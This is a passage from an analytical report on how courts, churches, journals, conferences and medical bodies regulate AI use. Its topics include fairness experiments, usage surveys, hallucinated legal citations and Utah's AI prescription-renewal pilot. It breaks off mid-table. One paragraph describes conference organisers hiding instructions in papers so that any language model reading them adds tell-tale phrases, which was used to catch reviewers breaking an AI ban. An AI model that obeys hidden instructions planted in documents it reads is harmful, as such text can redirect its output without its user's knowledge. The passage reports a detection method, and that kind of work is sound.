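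In an earlier experiment, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested GPT-4o on a war-crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in a study by Spamann and Lars Klöhn. The precedent varied, as did whether the defendant had expressed deep regret or mocked the tribunal. When the precedent supported a conviction and the defendant had expressed regret, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, but only 40% of the judges did. When the defendant was unrepentant, all of the judges upheld it. GPT-4o's decisions were much closer to those of 91 law students who had taken the same test than to the judges'.

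None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. That weakens the argument that judges are accountable because they must explain their decisions, since a higher court can review only the reasons they give. But only about eight judges decided each version of the case, so a few votes could have changed the result. Remorse may also be relevant to the defendant's intent, in which case the judges were not ignoring the law. GPT-4o worked from summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent because the full texts were too long.

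Running one model 200 times on the same papers shows how consistent its answers are for those papers, but not how it would respond if they were worded differently. Posner and Saran cite tests in which some older models changed their answers to up to half of the legal questions when asked again. Both experiments also gave the model a finished record, so neither tested whether it could decide which witness is lying, as judges at trial have to do.

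### Whether people find an AI judge fair

Litigants may consider a model unfair even if it follows the law perfectly. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked 1,710 Americans in September 2020 to read about a man who loses a dispute over a smudged camera lens, a request for bail, or a plea for a shorter sentence. Some read that a person had decided the case and others that an algorithm had, with both described as highly accurate. Participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair on a seven-point scale. In a second study of 5,086 people, which used only the bail case, the gap was 0.58 points, or roughly a third of a standard deviation.

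The stakes made no clear difference to the gap, which was about as large for a $2,500 camera as for ten years in prison. One might expect people to want a human most when a judge is weighing blame.

Participants rated the procedure about 0.3 points fairer if John got a hearing, and about 0.3 points fairer if anyone could follow how the decision-maker had weighed each factor. Each change raised the rating about as much for the AI judge as for the human judge. Together they roughly equal the gap between the two, so an AI judge that gave John a hearing and used a clear method would seem about as fair as a human judge who did neither. This comparison is useful for disputes that officials now settle on paper, but less useful for trials, where a human judge who holds a hearing and explains the decision would again seem fairer.

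The researchers also estimated why people rated the algorithm lower. Doubts about its accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and doubts about its thoroughness for 27%. The belief that it could not understand John's perspective accounted for 12%, and the feeling that he had no chance to speak for 2%. Participants evidently did not fully believe the description of the algorithm as highly accurate. The researchers acknowledge that these shares depend on a strong, untestable assumption, but the estimates suggest that much of the resistance to AI judges comes from expecting them to perform poorly.

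In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, three of the same researchers and two colleagues (Chen, Hermstrüwer et al., 2026) later tested a mixed court, in which a human judge reads an algorithm's recommendation and makes the final decision. Across two experiments with 7,651 participants in all, people again rated the algorithm alone as less fair than a human judge. Overall, they rated the mixed court about as fair as the human judge, even when the human barely looked at the recommendation. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose et al., 2026), which reports an experiment with 264 people, also found that people rated mixed decisions much like human ones.

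Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues use "human-washing" for the danger that a token human check can make a flawed algorithm look legitimate. The physician who signs 300 renewals a day without reading them would probably satisfy most of the public. A court or clinic therefore cannot treat public trust as evidence that its reviewers review anything, and would have to look at how long they spend on each case and how often they overrule the software. There is some evidence that judges do not simply obey the software. *Man and machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of studies of AI decision aids, found that the aids had little or no effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A finished draft ruling might sway a judge more than a risk score does, though, because it also supplies the reasons.

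Acceptance also varies by group. In the 2026 experiments, human review closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, an announcement for a seminar on an earlier version of the research, describes a smaller initial gap among Black participants than among white ones. A 2024 study by Kim and Peng, summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), likewise found that Americans generally preferred human judges but that racial and ethnic minorities were more open to AI ones. People who expect less from human courts may feel they have less to lose with an AI judge, though none of these studies proves this is the reason.

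In the online experiment reported in *Ruled by robots* (2024), more than 60% of participants chose an algorithm over a person to make decisions about redistribution, but they rated the human decisions more favourably. Their ratings depended mainly on what they stood to gain and on their own idea of fairness, so polling people only on who should decide may not predict how they will feel about the outcome.

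### Medical advice and therapy

In medicine, researchers have more often had people rate work without telling them whether a human or an AI produced it. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues took 195 questions from a Reddit forum where doctors answer the public, and had ChatGPT answer them as well. The raters were health professionals, not the patients who had asked the questions. Without knowing the source, they preferred the chatbot's answer in 79% of comparisons and rated 45% of its answers as empathetic or very empathetic, against 5% of the doctors'. The doctors were volunteers who wrote 52 words on average, while the chatbot wrote 211, so length probably explains part of the difference.

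Google researchers ran a closer comparison, published in *Nature* in 2025. Actors playing patients held text conversations with either a primary care doctor or AMIE, a language model that Google had adapted for taking a medical history and reaching a diagnosis. The actors did not know which one they were talking to. The study used 159 scenarios and 20 doctors. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors', and specialists who reviewed the conversations rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. The actors rated it higher on 25 of 26, including measures of courtesy and listening.

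Typing suited AMIE better than the doctors, who normally see and examine their patients. The patients were also actors, who had a fixed illness and a script and did not have to follow a treatment at home. But the result undercuts the claim that only a person can supply warmth in a consultation, at least if warmth means what a patient notices. Models have improved since, so it would be unwise to defend human doctors on the grounds that they are better at conversation.

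The most useful evidence on therapy is a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built on a language model. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to either four weeks with the chatbot or a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell by 0.85 to 0.90 standard deviations more in the chatbot group, a large effect. Participants rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a therapist.

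Participants in the Therabot trial knew that they were talking to software, so the trial tested both performance and acceptance, though only among people willing to enrol. Because it compared Therabot with a waiting list, the trial shows that using it for a month was better than no treatment, but not whether it was as good as a therapist. Staff also watched the conversations and could step in, which a company with millions of users might not do. The American Psychological Association had cited a lack of evidence when it warned against chatbots. The trial provides the kind of evidence it asked for, but only for one purpose-built product, not the general chatbots that most people use.

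Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak (2024) tested how much an AI label matters when people want comfort. They asked people to describe a difficult situation and sent each of them a reply. To separate the two effects, they varied both who had written the reply and who the recipient thought had written it. AI's replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but an AI label made them feel less heard.

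Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 participants, in which AI wrote every reply and the researchers labelled some of them as human. People found the replies with a human label more empathetic and supportive, especially when the replies expressed shared feeling and care. They also rated a reply lower if they suspected that the person who sent it had used AI. This matters for pastors and therapists who use AI drafts. The argument from accountability does not rule out an AI-drafted condolence letter that a priest reads, approves and signs, but a widow who suspects he used AI may take less comfort from it.

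### What a label effect proves

The finding that the same words comfort people less when they are labeled as coming from an AI partly supports the argument from authenticity, since it shows that people care who is speaking.

An AI label changes several beliefs at once. Someone who reads that an algorithm refused a defendant bail may think that it cannot give its word, or that it gets more cases wrong. Better performance could remove the second belief without changing the first. In the experiments on judges, doubts about accuracy and thoroughness seem to account for most of the part of the label's effect that the researchers could explain. The studies of empathy fit the argument from authenticity better, because the penalty for an AI label was largest when a reply claimed to share a feeling.

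Attitudes may also change with familiarity. Most participants in 2020 had never used a capable chatbot, while many people now ask one for advice every week. The fairness gap still appeared in the experiments published in 2026, so familiarity has not removed it yet. But the studies used different participants and procedures, so they cannot show whether the gap has narrowed. Repeating the 2020 experiment word for word would be an easy way to find out.

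Moran's version of the argument does not depend on people's attitudes. On his account, a machine cannot give an assurance even if everyone trusts it, just as a bank's accepting a forged signature does not make it valid. Nor would widespread distrust of AI show that he is right. Experiments can show a church or a court how its members will react to AI, but they cannot settle the moral question of whether a person who took comfort from a machine they thought was human has been wronged.

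### What the designs cannot show

Nearly all of these experiments are short. People heard one sermon, read one story or received one reply, and even the therapy trial gave patients only four weeks of treatment. A machine that seems charming or alarming at first can seem ordinary after a year. Jackson and colleagues found that, once they adjusted for readers' lower opinion of an AI author, the AI label *raised* commitment by 1.2 points on the ten-point scale, perhaps because an AI sermon was a novelty.

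Most participants also had nothing at stake. Reading about John Smith's bail is very different from spending the night in a cell, and a person who has lost a real case may want someone to blame. Participants chose between a human and a machine as if both were available, but many real litigants and patients must choose between a machine now and a human in several months, or between a machine and nobody. An experiment that offers a human immediately and for free may therefore overstate how many people would turn AI down.

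Paid online survey takers are also probably more comfortable with computers than the average parishioner or defendant, and quotas for age, sex and race do not correct for this difference. The legal experiments used real judges, but the judges worked under time pressure and without clerks or colleagues.

None of these experiments tested accountability either. Each ended with the sermon, verdict or advice, and nobody had to investigate, correct or answer for any mistakes. Utah's pilot, in which AI renews prescriptions for actual patients, can produce evidence about accountability because its mistakes have consequences.

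No trial can test the argument from inspiration, because researchers cannot observe whether God guided a speaker. An experiment in which Latter-day Saints heard a hundred talks, half of them written by AI, would not force anyone to change their mind. If the listeners felt the Spirit equally in both halves, a believer could say that God had touched them despite the machine, or that they had mistaken ordinary emotion for the Spirit. If they felt it only in the human talks, a sceptic could attribute the difference to better writing.

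Besides their claims about inspiration, church leaders make some that can be tested. Pope Leo told his priests that intelligence, like a muscle, dies without exercise. A diocese could test this by having half of a group of volunteer priests prepare homilies with AI for a year and the other half without it, then asking all of them to write one unaided.

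## How far members follow the rules

To find out whether preachers, judges and authors follow the rules of their own professional or religious bodies, researchers have to ask them what they do or count the traces of AI in what they publish and file, because experiments cannot answer the question.

Surveys can cover private conduct, such as a pastor preparing a sermon at home, but people choose whether to reply and how much to admit. Counts do not depend on anyone's honesty, but they miss uses that leave no trace, such as a judge reading a chatbot's summary before reading all the papers. Most of the rules also allow some uses of AI, so a high figure for use does not show how many members break the rules.

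### Clergy

Polls of American clergy put their use of AI at 10% to 87%, depending on the question. Lifeway Research, the polling arm of a Southern Baptist publisher, telephoned 1,003 Protestant pastors in September 2025. Barna, a Christian polling firm, ran a survey with the church technology company Gloo and reported it in Barna's *New Research* and Gloo's *Pastors Are Using AI More Than You Think*. Barna ran another with Pushpay, which sells software to churches, according to Christian Today's *Most pastors are using AI despite some concerns*. The 2026 State of AI in the Church survey questioned church leaders, and its results appear on the trade site ChurchTechToday and in *Your Church Needs an AI Policy, and Here's How To Start* (2026) by Exponential, a network that helps people found churches.

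| Poll | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lifeway, 2025 | General approach to AI | 10% use it regularly, 32% are experimenting, 18% avoid it on purpose |
| Barna and Gloo, 2026 | Any use in ministry | 13% use none |
| Barna and Gloo, 2026 | Writing or editing sermons | 24% do so with AI |
| Barna and Pushpay, 2026 | Any use | 24% never use it |
| State of AI in the Church, 2026 | Frequency of use | 78% use it weekly or daily |
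| State of AI in the Church, 2026 | Sermon preparation | 64% of those who preach have used it |

Lifeway's figures are the lowest. Its poll is the oldest, and its results are the only ones not tied to a technology company or an AI guide for churches. Pastors who like AI are more likely to answer a survey about it, which may explain some of the gap.

Barna's 24% and a 12% figure from 2024 do not show that sermon writing with AI has nearly doubled, as Barna concludes. The 2024 figure was the share of pastors who were *comfortable* with writing sermons that way. Some comfortable pastors never do it, and a few uneasy ones probably do. The State of AI in the Church survey has tracked AI use in sermon preparation for three years and found 43%, 64% and 64%.

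These figures don't show how many preachers break a rule. "Preparation" includes looking up a Greek word, which the Latter-day Saint Handbook would allow but Pope Leo's invitation to his priests, taken literally, would not. Lifeway surveyed only Protestants, and neither text addresses them. Most of their churches also seem to have no AI policy. Exponential reports that 9% of churches have a formal one. Pushpay found that 5% do, although 64% of leaders called such policies important. Both organisations published these numbers while urging churches to write policies, and Pushpay has products to sell, but even if the true share were three times as high, most pastors would have no written rule to follow.

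Pastors worry about the same things as the bodies that write rules. According to Lifeway figures in Christianity Today (2026), evangelical pastors were more likely than mainline pastors (58% to 51%) to object that God shares his word through people and AI is not a person, which is close to the argument from inspiration. Mainline pastors were more likely to worry about plagiarism (65% to 56%).

In the Lifeway research, US Protestant churchgoers were evenly divided about pastors using AI to prepare sermons, with 44% seeing nothing wrong with it and 43% disagreeing. People object far more when AI gives the spiritual advice. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 American adults, 73% said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. The public seems to make roughly the same distinction as the churches, between AI that helps a minister and AI that replaces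 one.

### Judges, lawyers and doctors

Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) ran the best survey of judges, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. Working with the New York City Bar Association, they wrote to a random sample of 502 US federal judges in late 2025. Of the 112 who replied, more than 60% had used generative AI in their judicial work (LawSites, 2026), but only 22.4%, or about 25 judges, used it weekly or daily (Northwestern Engineering, *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, 2026).

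The survey selected judges at random, but 390 of them did not reply, so its results may not be representative. The true share of judges who have used AI could be anywhere from about 13%, if none of those 390 had used it, to about 91%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but judges with no interest in AI had little reason to reply, so the survey's figure of 60% is probably too high.

*Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that legal research was the most common use and that a third of the judges let their staff use AI. Federal guidance allows judges to use AI for research as long as they check the results. Survey answers about whether they check would be hard to trust, since few judges will tell a researcher that they didn't.

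For a report on generative AI, the National Center for State Courts questioned judges it had picked because they were early adopters, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. All of them use the technology, but this doesn't show how common it is among judges in general. They mostly use it to plan training events and draft speeches, though some have it summarise long filings or draft written work.

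Estimates of AI use among lawyers can vary widely with a survey's sponsor and wording. In 2024, the American Bar Association's technology survey found that 30% of lawyers' offices used AI, while Clio, which sells software to law firms, found that 79% of "legal professionals" did, a group that includes paralegals and office staff. Both figures are out of date, and AI use has surely risen since.

The physicians' figure of 81% comes from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which 1,692 doctors answered between 15 January and 2 February. The 2023 figure was 38%, according to the Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*. The Association does not sell AI, but its figures still need careful reading. *Physicians' AI use doubles in 3 years* (Becker's) describes the 81% as "awareness or use", which would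 include doctors who know their hospital has an AI tool but never use it. TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* reports 72% of 2,051 physicians for the same survey. The Association counted some partial responses, which may account for part of the discrepancy, but I would not trust either percentage to within ten points.

Doctors most often used AI to summarise research and write up notes, according to AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results*. The Federation of State Medical Boards allows both if the doctor takes responsibility for the result. It also wants doctors to tell patients about the AI they use, but a count of users doesn't show whether they do.

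Nearly half of the same physicians said they would never or rarely want patients to use AI to interpret their own scans or pathology results. Patients are less sure what they want. In December 2022, 60% of the 11,000 American adults Pew surveyed said they would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI for diagnosis and treatment. By mid-2024, about one adult in six was asking a chatbot for health information at least once a month, according to the health policy organisation KFF. The two findings are compatible, since someone may want a human doctor and still ask a chatbot questions.

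On legal advice, people's conduct is more informative than their opinions. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examines about 2.8 million federal civil cases filed from 2008 to 2025 and finds that more plaintiffs have gone to court without a lawyer since generative AI arrived. It also checks a sample of their complaints for signs of AI drafting. The study is descriptive, so it cannot show that chatbots caused the rise. Bar associations' rules do not bind these litigants.

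### How researchers estimate AI text

Journals offer a harder test than surveys, because researchers can examine the papers themselves. They cannot reliably tell whether AI wrote one particular paper, but they can estimate how much AI text a large batch contains. Liang (2025) describes a widely used way to do it:

1. Collect papers from before ChatGPT's release, which people must have written.
2. Have a language model produce or rewrite similar passages.
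3. Count how often each word appears in the human text and in the AI text.
4. Take a batch of new papers and find the mixture of the two that best reproduces its word counts.

Suppose people use the word "delve" in 1 sentence per 1,000 and a model uses it in 21. If a share α of the new sentences comes from the model, the word should appear in (1 − α) × 1 + α × 21 sentences per 1,000. If it appears in 5, then α = (5 − 1) / (21 − 1), or 20%. The real method uses many words at once and picks the α that makes all their counts together most probable (maximum likelihood estimation).

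The estimate becomes inaccurate when human or AI writing changes. If people pick up "delve" from reading AI text and now use it in 2 sentences per 1,000, the true share in the example is about 16%, not 20%. The method also misses AI text if a new model drops the word or authors delete the telltale words. Liang checked for overestimates on 3,000 papers from January to November 2022, when the true share was close to zero. Nobody can run that check on papers from 2026, because their true share is unknown.

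### Journals with and without a policy

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, applied this kind of estimate to the abstracts of 5.2 million papers published in 5,114 leading journals between January 2021 and June 2025. As of January 2025, 3,556 of the journals required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it, and 2 allowed it without disclosure. The researchers found no policy for the other 1,529.

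AI text rose steeply from 2023, at about the same rate in journals with a policy and journals without one. The result held within each broad field of science, and when He and Bu counted words associated with AI, ran a commercial detector, or used full texts instead of abstracts.

Nearly all of these policies permit AI writing, so the measured rise in AI text does not show that they are useless, although the paper's title comes close to suggesting it. Among journals that require disclosure, 96.8% allow AI for writing and editing. An author who discloses having a chatbot polish every paragraph has followed the rule but still adds to the measured rise. He and Bu acknowledge that their method cannot separate polishing from ghostwriting, so they cannot say how much of the AI text a policy would forbid.

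The comparison group is also a problem. The same scientists submit to journals with and without a policy, and they usually write a paper before they know which journal will take it. A researcher who learned from *Nature* in 2023 to be careful with ChatGPT stays careful when writing for a journal that has no policy. Papers drafted with AI for a journal with no policy are also sometimes rejected and sent to one that has a policy. The two groups would therefore show similar trends whether the rules had a large effect on everyone or no effect at all.

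He and Bu also did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, and some policies may have been only weeks old. Nearly 800 more journals began to require disclosure between January and October 2025. A much better test would follow those journals before and after the change and compare them with journals that had not yet changed.

### Who discloses

Most policies never tried to limit AI use, so disclosure is a fairer measure of compliance, and the journals do worse on it. Among 75,172 full-text papers published since 2023, He and Bu found 76 that disclosed AI help with writing, or about 0.1%. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later. They estimate that about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it. This ratio is rough because it divides a share of text by a share of papers.

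About 70% of the journals had a policy, and two-thirds of the disclosures came from journals with one. If the full-text sample had a similar make-up, authors disclosed no more often where a policy required it.

Some authors may have disclosed their use of AI in a cover letter, which readers never see. Others may not have known the rule, or may have thought it did not cover grammar. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* stresses another reason: authors expect editors and reviewers to think less of a paper that discloses AI use. If so, authors who disclose risk a harsher judgment than those who don't, and a journal that cannot detect undisclosed use has little to offer them in return.

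Authors disclose AI use more often when journals require them to answer a question about it. JAMA Network and BMJ journals ask during submission, and two research letters found that 3.3% to 5.7% of authors reported using AI, according to the blog summary *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (Awesome Capital, 2026). That is roughly ten times He and Bu's latest rate, but far below any plausible estimate of use.

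Quanta Magazine reported that by late November 2026 about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions. De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, did a smaller count by hand for *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), opening all 152 new preprints in two fields from 14 to 18 September.

| Statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |
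| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |

The gap between 0.43% and about half exists partly because He and Bu's disclosure figures stop in early 2025, when models were far less useful for proofs. The two groups also disclose different things. Scientists gain nothing by admitting to AI editing, while mathematicians who name the model that found a lemma are reporting where an idea came from, much as they would thank a colleague. Mathematicians had also spent the year arguing in public about credit, and most of these preprints had not yet been subject to a journal's rules. A professional norm seems to have led to more disclosure here than written policies had elsewhere.

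De Bie then emailed every paper's authors and asked them to add a statement or improve the one they had. By the time he wrote, he had received 33 replies, some of them generated by AI, and several authors had promised to add a statement when they revised. Springer has told one journal's editors that it will require AI statements for all new submissions by the end of the year, which will show whether a mandate gets the other half to include one.

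### AI-written peer reviews

Reviewers also work in private, and conferences have gone further than journals in checking on them. Liang and other researchers estimated that language models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four machine-learning and robotics conferences in 2023 and 2024. The share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells AI detection software, reported that AI had fully written about 21% of the reviews for ICLR, one of the largest machine-learning conferences.

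Those estimates do not identify who broke a rule, but in 2026 the organisers of ICML, another large conference, found a way to do so. Some of its reviewers had agreed not to use language models. The organisers hid instructions in the submitted papers telling any model to include certain phrases in its review. A reviewer who pasted the file into a chatbot and copied the answer would copy the phrases too, without noticing. The organisers caught about 500 reviewers this way and rejected the roughly 500 papers those reviewers had submitted.

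The trap caught about 1% of all reviews, and it probably missed reviewers who rewrote the chatbot's text. Hundreds of reviewers broke the rule even though they had accepted an explicit ban and knew that their own papers were at stake, so a policy that depends on trust alone will probably do worse.

NeurIPS (2026), a third machine-learning conference, set a similarly strict rule for its track for position papers, which argue a case instead of reporting results. Authors had to write the papers substantially themselves and could use AI only for copy-editing or similar changes. A strict rule makes compliance easier to measure, because AI-written text then counts as evidence of a breach.

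### Invented references

Scientists and lawyers promise that their references are real, and anyone can check those references without asking how the document was written. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of the references from 2025 cited works that do not exist. Small teams and early-career authors produced a disproportionate share of these. Journals and preprint servers caught only a fraction of the errors.

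Most counts of court cases involving false AI material come from a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris. It lists decisions in cases where AI produced false material, including invented cases, false quotations and misdescribed rulings. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database held 2,334 cases on 23 November. Eleven months earlier, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712.

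The number of cases now seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the first 54 days of the fourth, a pace of about 200 for the quarter.

Part of that fall appears only because cases reach the database late. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. Since the database held only about 712 at the end of December 2025, Charlotin must have added more than 200 older cases afterwards. Just 86 late additions would bring the third quarter up to the first quarter's total. The fourth-quarter drop is large enough that some of it is probably real.

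Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) casts some doubt on that, finding that newer GPT models do not consistently invent fewer legal citations, and that they cite more cases per document and more obscure ones. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. But GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and many lawyers use products that search a legal database before answering, so these tests may not reflect what people file today.

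Court fines and bar rules could also explain a fall. Self-represented litigants are a rough comparison group because they are not subject to bar discipline, though judges can still fine them. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) breaks down Charlotin's American cases as of 27 July.

| | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| All US cases | 524 | 668 |
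| Self-represented litigants | 308 | 405 |
| Lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| Fines and other monetary sanctions | 97 | 58 |
| Referrals for discipline | 59 | 21 |

Lawyers accounted for 40% of the cases in 2025 and 38% in 2026. If bar rules were restraining lawyers much more than everyone else, their share should have fallen by more than two percentage points. The comparison is imperfect because more people now go to court without a lawyer, which by itself should lower the lawyers' share.

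Judges imposed fines in 19% of the cases in 2025 but only 9% in 2026, and referrals fell from 11% to 3%, although Langham describes the figures as a crackdown. Some penalties for 2026 will come in later orders. Judges may also have become used to the problem, or may be saving fines for the worst offenders.

The most common fines in Langham's figures are between $1,000 and $5,000, but these make up less than half of the total. The *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) from Vaquill, a company that sells legal AI, covers 19 American matters in which courts penalised lawyers. The smallest fines on individual lawyers were $1,000. The largest total, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, was $110,204, including $94,704 for the other side's legal fees. In 13 of the 19 matters, the court imposed a penalty other than a fine, such as suspending a lawyer or removing one from the case.

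Judges tend to punish a lawyer's response to a mistake as much as the mistake itself. A federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and said the penalty would probably have been lighter if she had accepted responsibility. Another appeals court suspended two lawyers for six months after one of them had told the judges three times that nobody had used AI. Courts also sanction lawyers who sign a document without reading it. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a colleague drafted a motion with the firm's own AI platform, and the two lawyers who signed it unread paid $1,000 each. The sanctions held lawyers accountable as the bar associations intend, but only after the false cases had reached a judge.

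It is harder to say whether the penalties deter anyone. In one Colorado case, the court fined the same lead lawyer in 2025 and again in 2026, the second time for attributing a real decision to a higher court. A federal appeals court wrote in March that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate". Having a policy does not guarantee compliance either. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer fined $2,500 over false quotations. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had a policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When he learned that the quotations did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place.

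Charlotin himself does not think there are many cases, all things considered. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) counted about 955 such cases among roughly 40 million American court cases filed since January 2023, or one in 42,000. Clio sells AI tools to lawyers, so it has an interest in the rate looking low. Many of the 40 million cases involved little or no legal argument, such as uncontested debt claims. The 955 also include only the cases that somebody caught.

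The errors are also becoming harder to catch. In February, a federal appeals court observed that they now often take the form of false quotations or statements of law (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal, 21 of the 23 quotations in the opening brief were fabricated, although most of the cases it cited were real. A clerk who checked only whether the cases existed would have missed most of the fabrications, and so would a count that relies on clerks and opposing lawyers to notice them.

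## A medical board against a state pilot: Utah, 2026

In April 2026, Utah's medical board asked for the immediate suspension of an AI system that renews patients' prescriptions under a state waiver. State officials refused the next day. The board had no authority over the system, whereas courts can fine lawyers who cite invented cases because lawyers answer to them. Both sides gave their reasons in writing, and the state has since published data and described changes, so the dispute is the best test so far of how a profession's objection affects a system already in use.

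### How Utah got round the licensing rule

In 2024 the Utah legislature passed SB 149, which created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the state's Department of Commerce. The office opened that July, according to Government Technology, and runs a regulatory sandbox open to every industry. Companies can apply to deploy an AI product that existing law forbids or does not clearly allow. If the office grants a waiver, it collects data and reports to the legislature. Zach Boyd, the office's director, explained the rationale in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, saying applicants argue that the lawmakers who wrote the old rules probably never meant to block this kind of product.

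Doctronic, which offers a free public health chatbot and $39 video visits with doctors, applied to have its AI renew prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets the terms. The contract runs for 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more.

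The waiver is a promise not to enforce the law. Utah's Division of Professional Licensing, which enforces the state's licensing rules, also signed the contract and agreed not to act against Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals, which would otherwise count as unlicensed practice. It also agreed not to discipline a clinician whose only part in a renewal is to be "the named prescriber". Patients can still sue, and federal law still applies.

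The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot in January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), which describes it as the country's first state-approved programme of its kind. The pilot did not need the medical board's consent, because the board only advises the Division. Doctronic had written in its proposal that the trial would give the board a chance to learn, and had promised to share the results with it, but the board heard about the agreement only after the system was live.

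### What the software may do

A patient opens a free account, proves their identity and photographs the label on their medicine. The software compares the label with Surescripts, a network that records what pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks the patient whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If a renewal seems appropriate, it authorises a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. It passes complicated or contradictory cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point.

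The software may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances such as opioids. The contract lists about 190 drugs that the software may renew. Many are mild, including vitamins, antihistamines and stool softeners, but some are riskier, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms.

Human review loosens over three phases:

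1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards.
3. After that, doctors check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Once the second phase begins, a patient may have taken the tablets for days before a doctor looks at the case.

### The letters of 20 and 21 April

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to both the process and the idea. Its members wrote that professionals with medical backgrounds should review such proposals in advance, and that the state had instead let "AI or other financial motivations" override this duty. They described refills as a task reserved for licensed practitioners, because each one is a new decision in which someone has to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without that, patients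 "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". The members strongly recommended suspending the pilot immediately, pending further discussion, and offered to help find safe ways to use AI in medicine.

Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, eight of them doctors and three physician assistants. The board's June minutes list one other doctor and two members who represent the public, none of whom had signed. They may have disagreed or missed the email. Still, the lack of a layperson's signature fits the suspicion that the profession was defending its territory.

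Boyd and Mark Steinagel, the director of the Utah Division of Professional Licensing, replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They wrote that the legislature had ordered these tests, that several medical professionals had vetted this one, and that the state had no interest in any company's profits. They refused to suspend the pilot, saying it was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. They reminded the board that it serves "in an advisory capacity" and invited it to review the data and comment on future proposals. In a footnote they added that such letters should come out of public meetings, and that the members had sidestepped the intent of the state's open-meetings law.

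Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, said the company was taking part in the process as designed (Cabrera, 2026, *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program*).

The officials did not really answer the board's main point. The board objected to refills without a doctor's assessment, and the officials replied that doctors were still assessing them for now. If the first phase is safe because of the doctor's review, its safety does not reassure us about the third, when doctors would see at most one renewal in ten. The officials' better argument is that the first phase is meant to test whether the software can be trusted later. Suspending the pilot in April would have stopped it at its safest stage and ended the collection of evidence that both sides said they wanted.

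### Five months of data

The state published the pilot's first results in May. The table applies the reported percentages to 1,000 requests, although the actual sample was small.

| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| ... and the first reviewing doctor agreed | about 655 |
| ... and only a second doctor agreed | about 43 |
| ... and neither doctor agreed | about 22 |
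| AI passed the case to a doctor | 280 |
| ... and the doctor thought that was right | about 193 |
| ... and the doctor thought it overcautious | about 87 |

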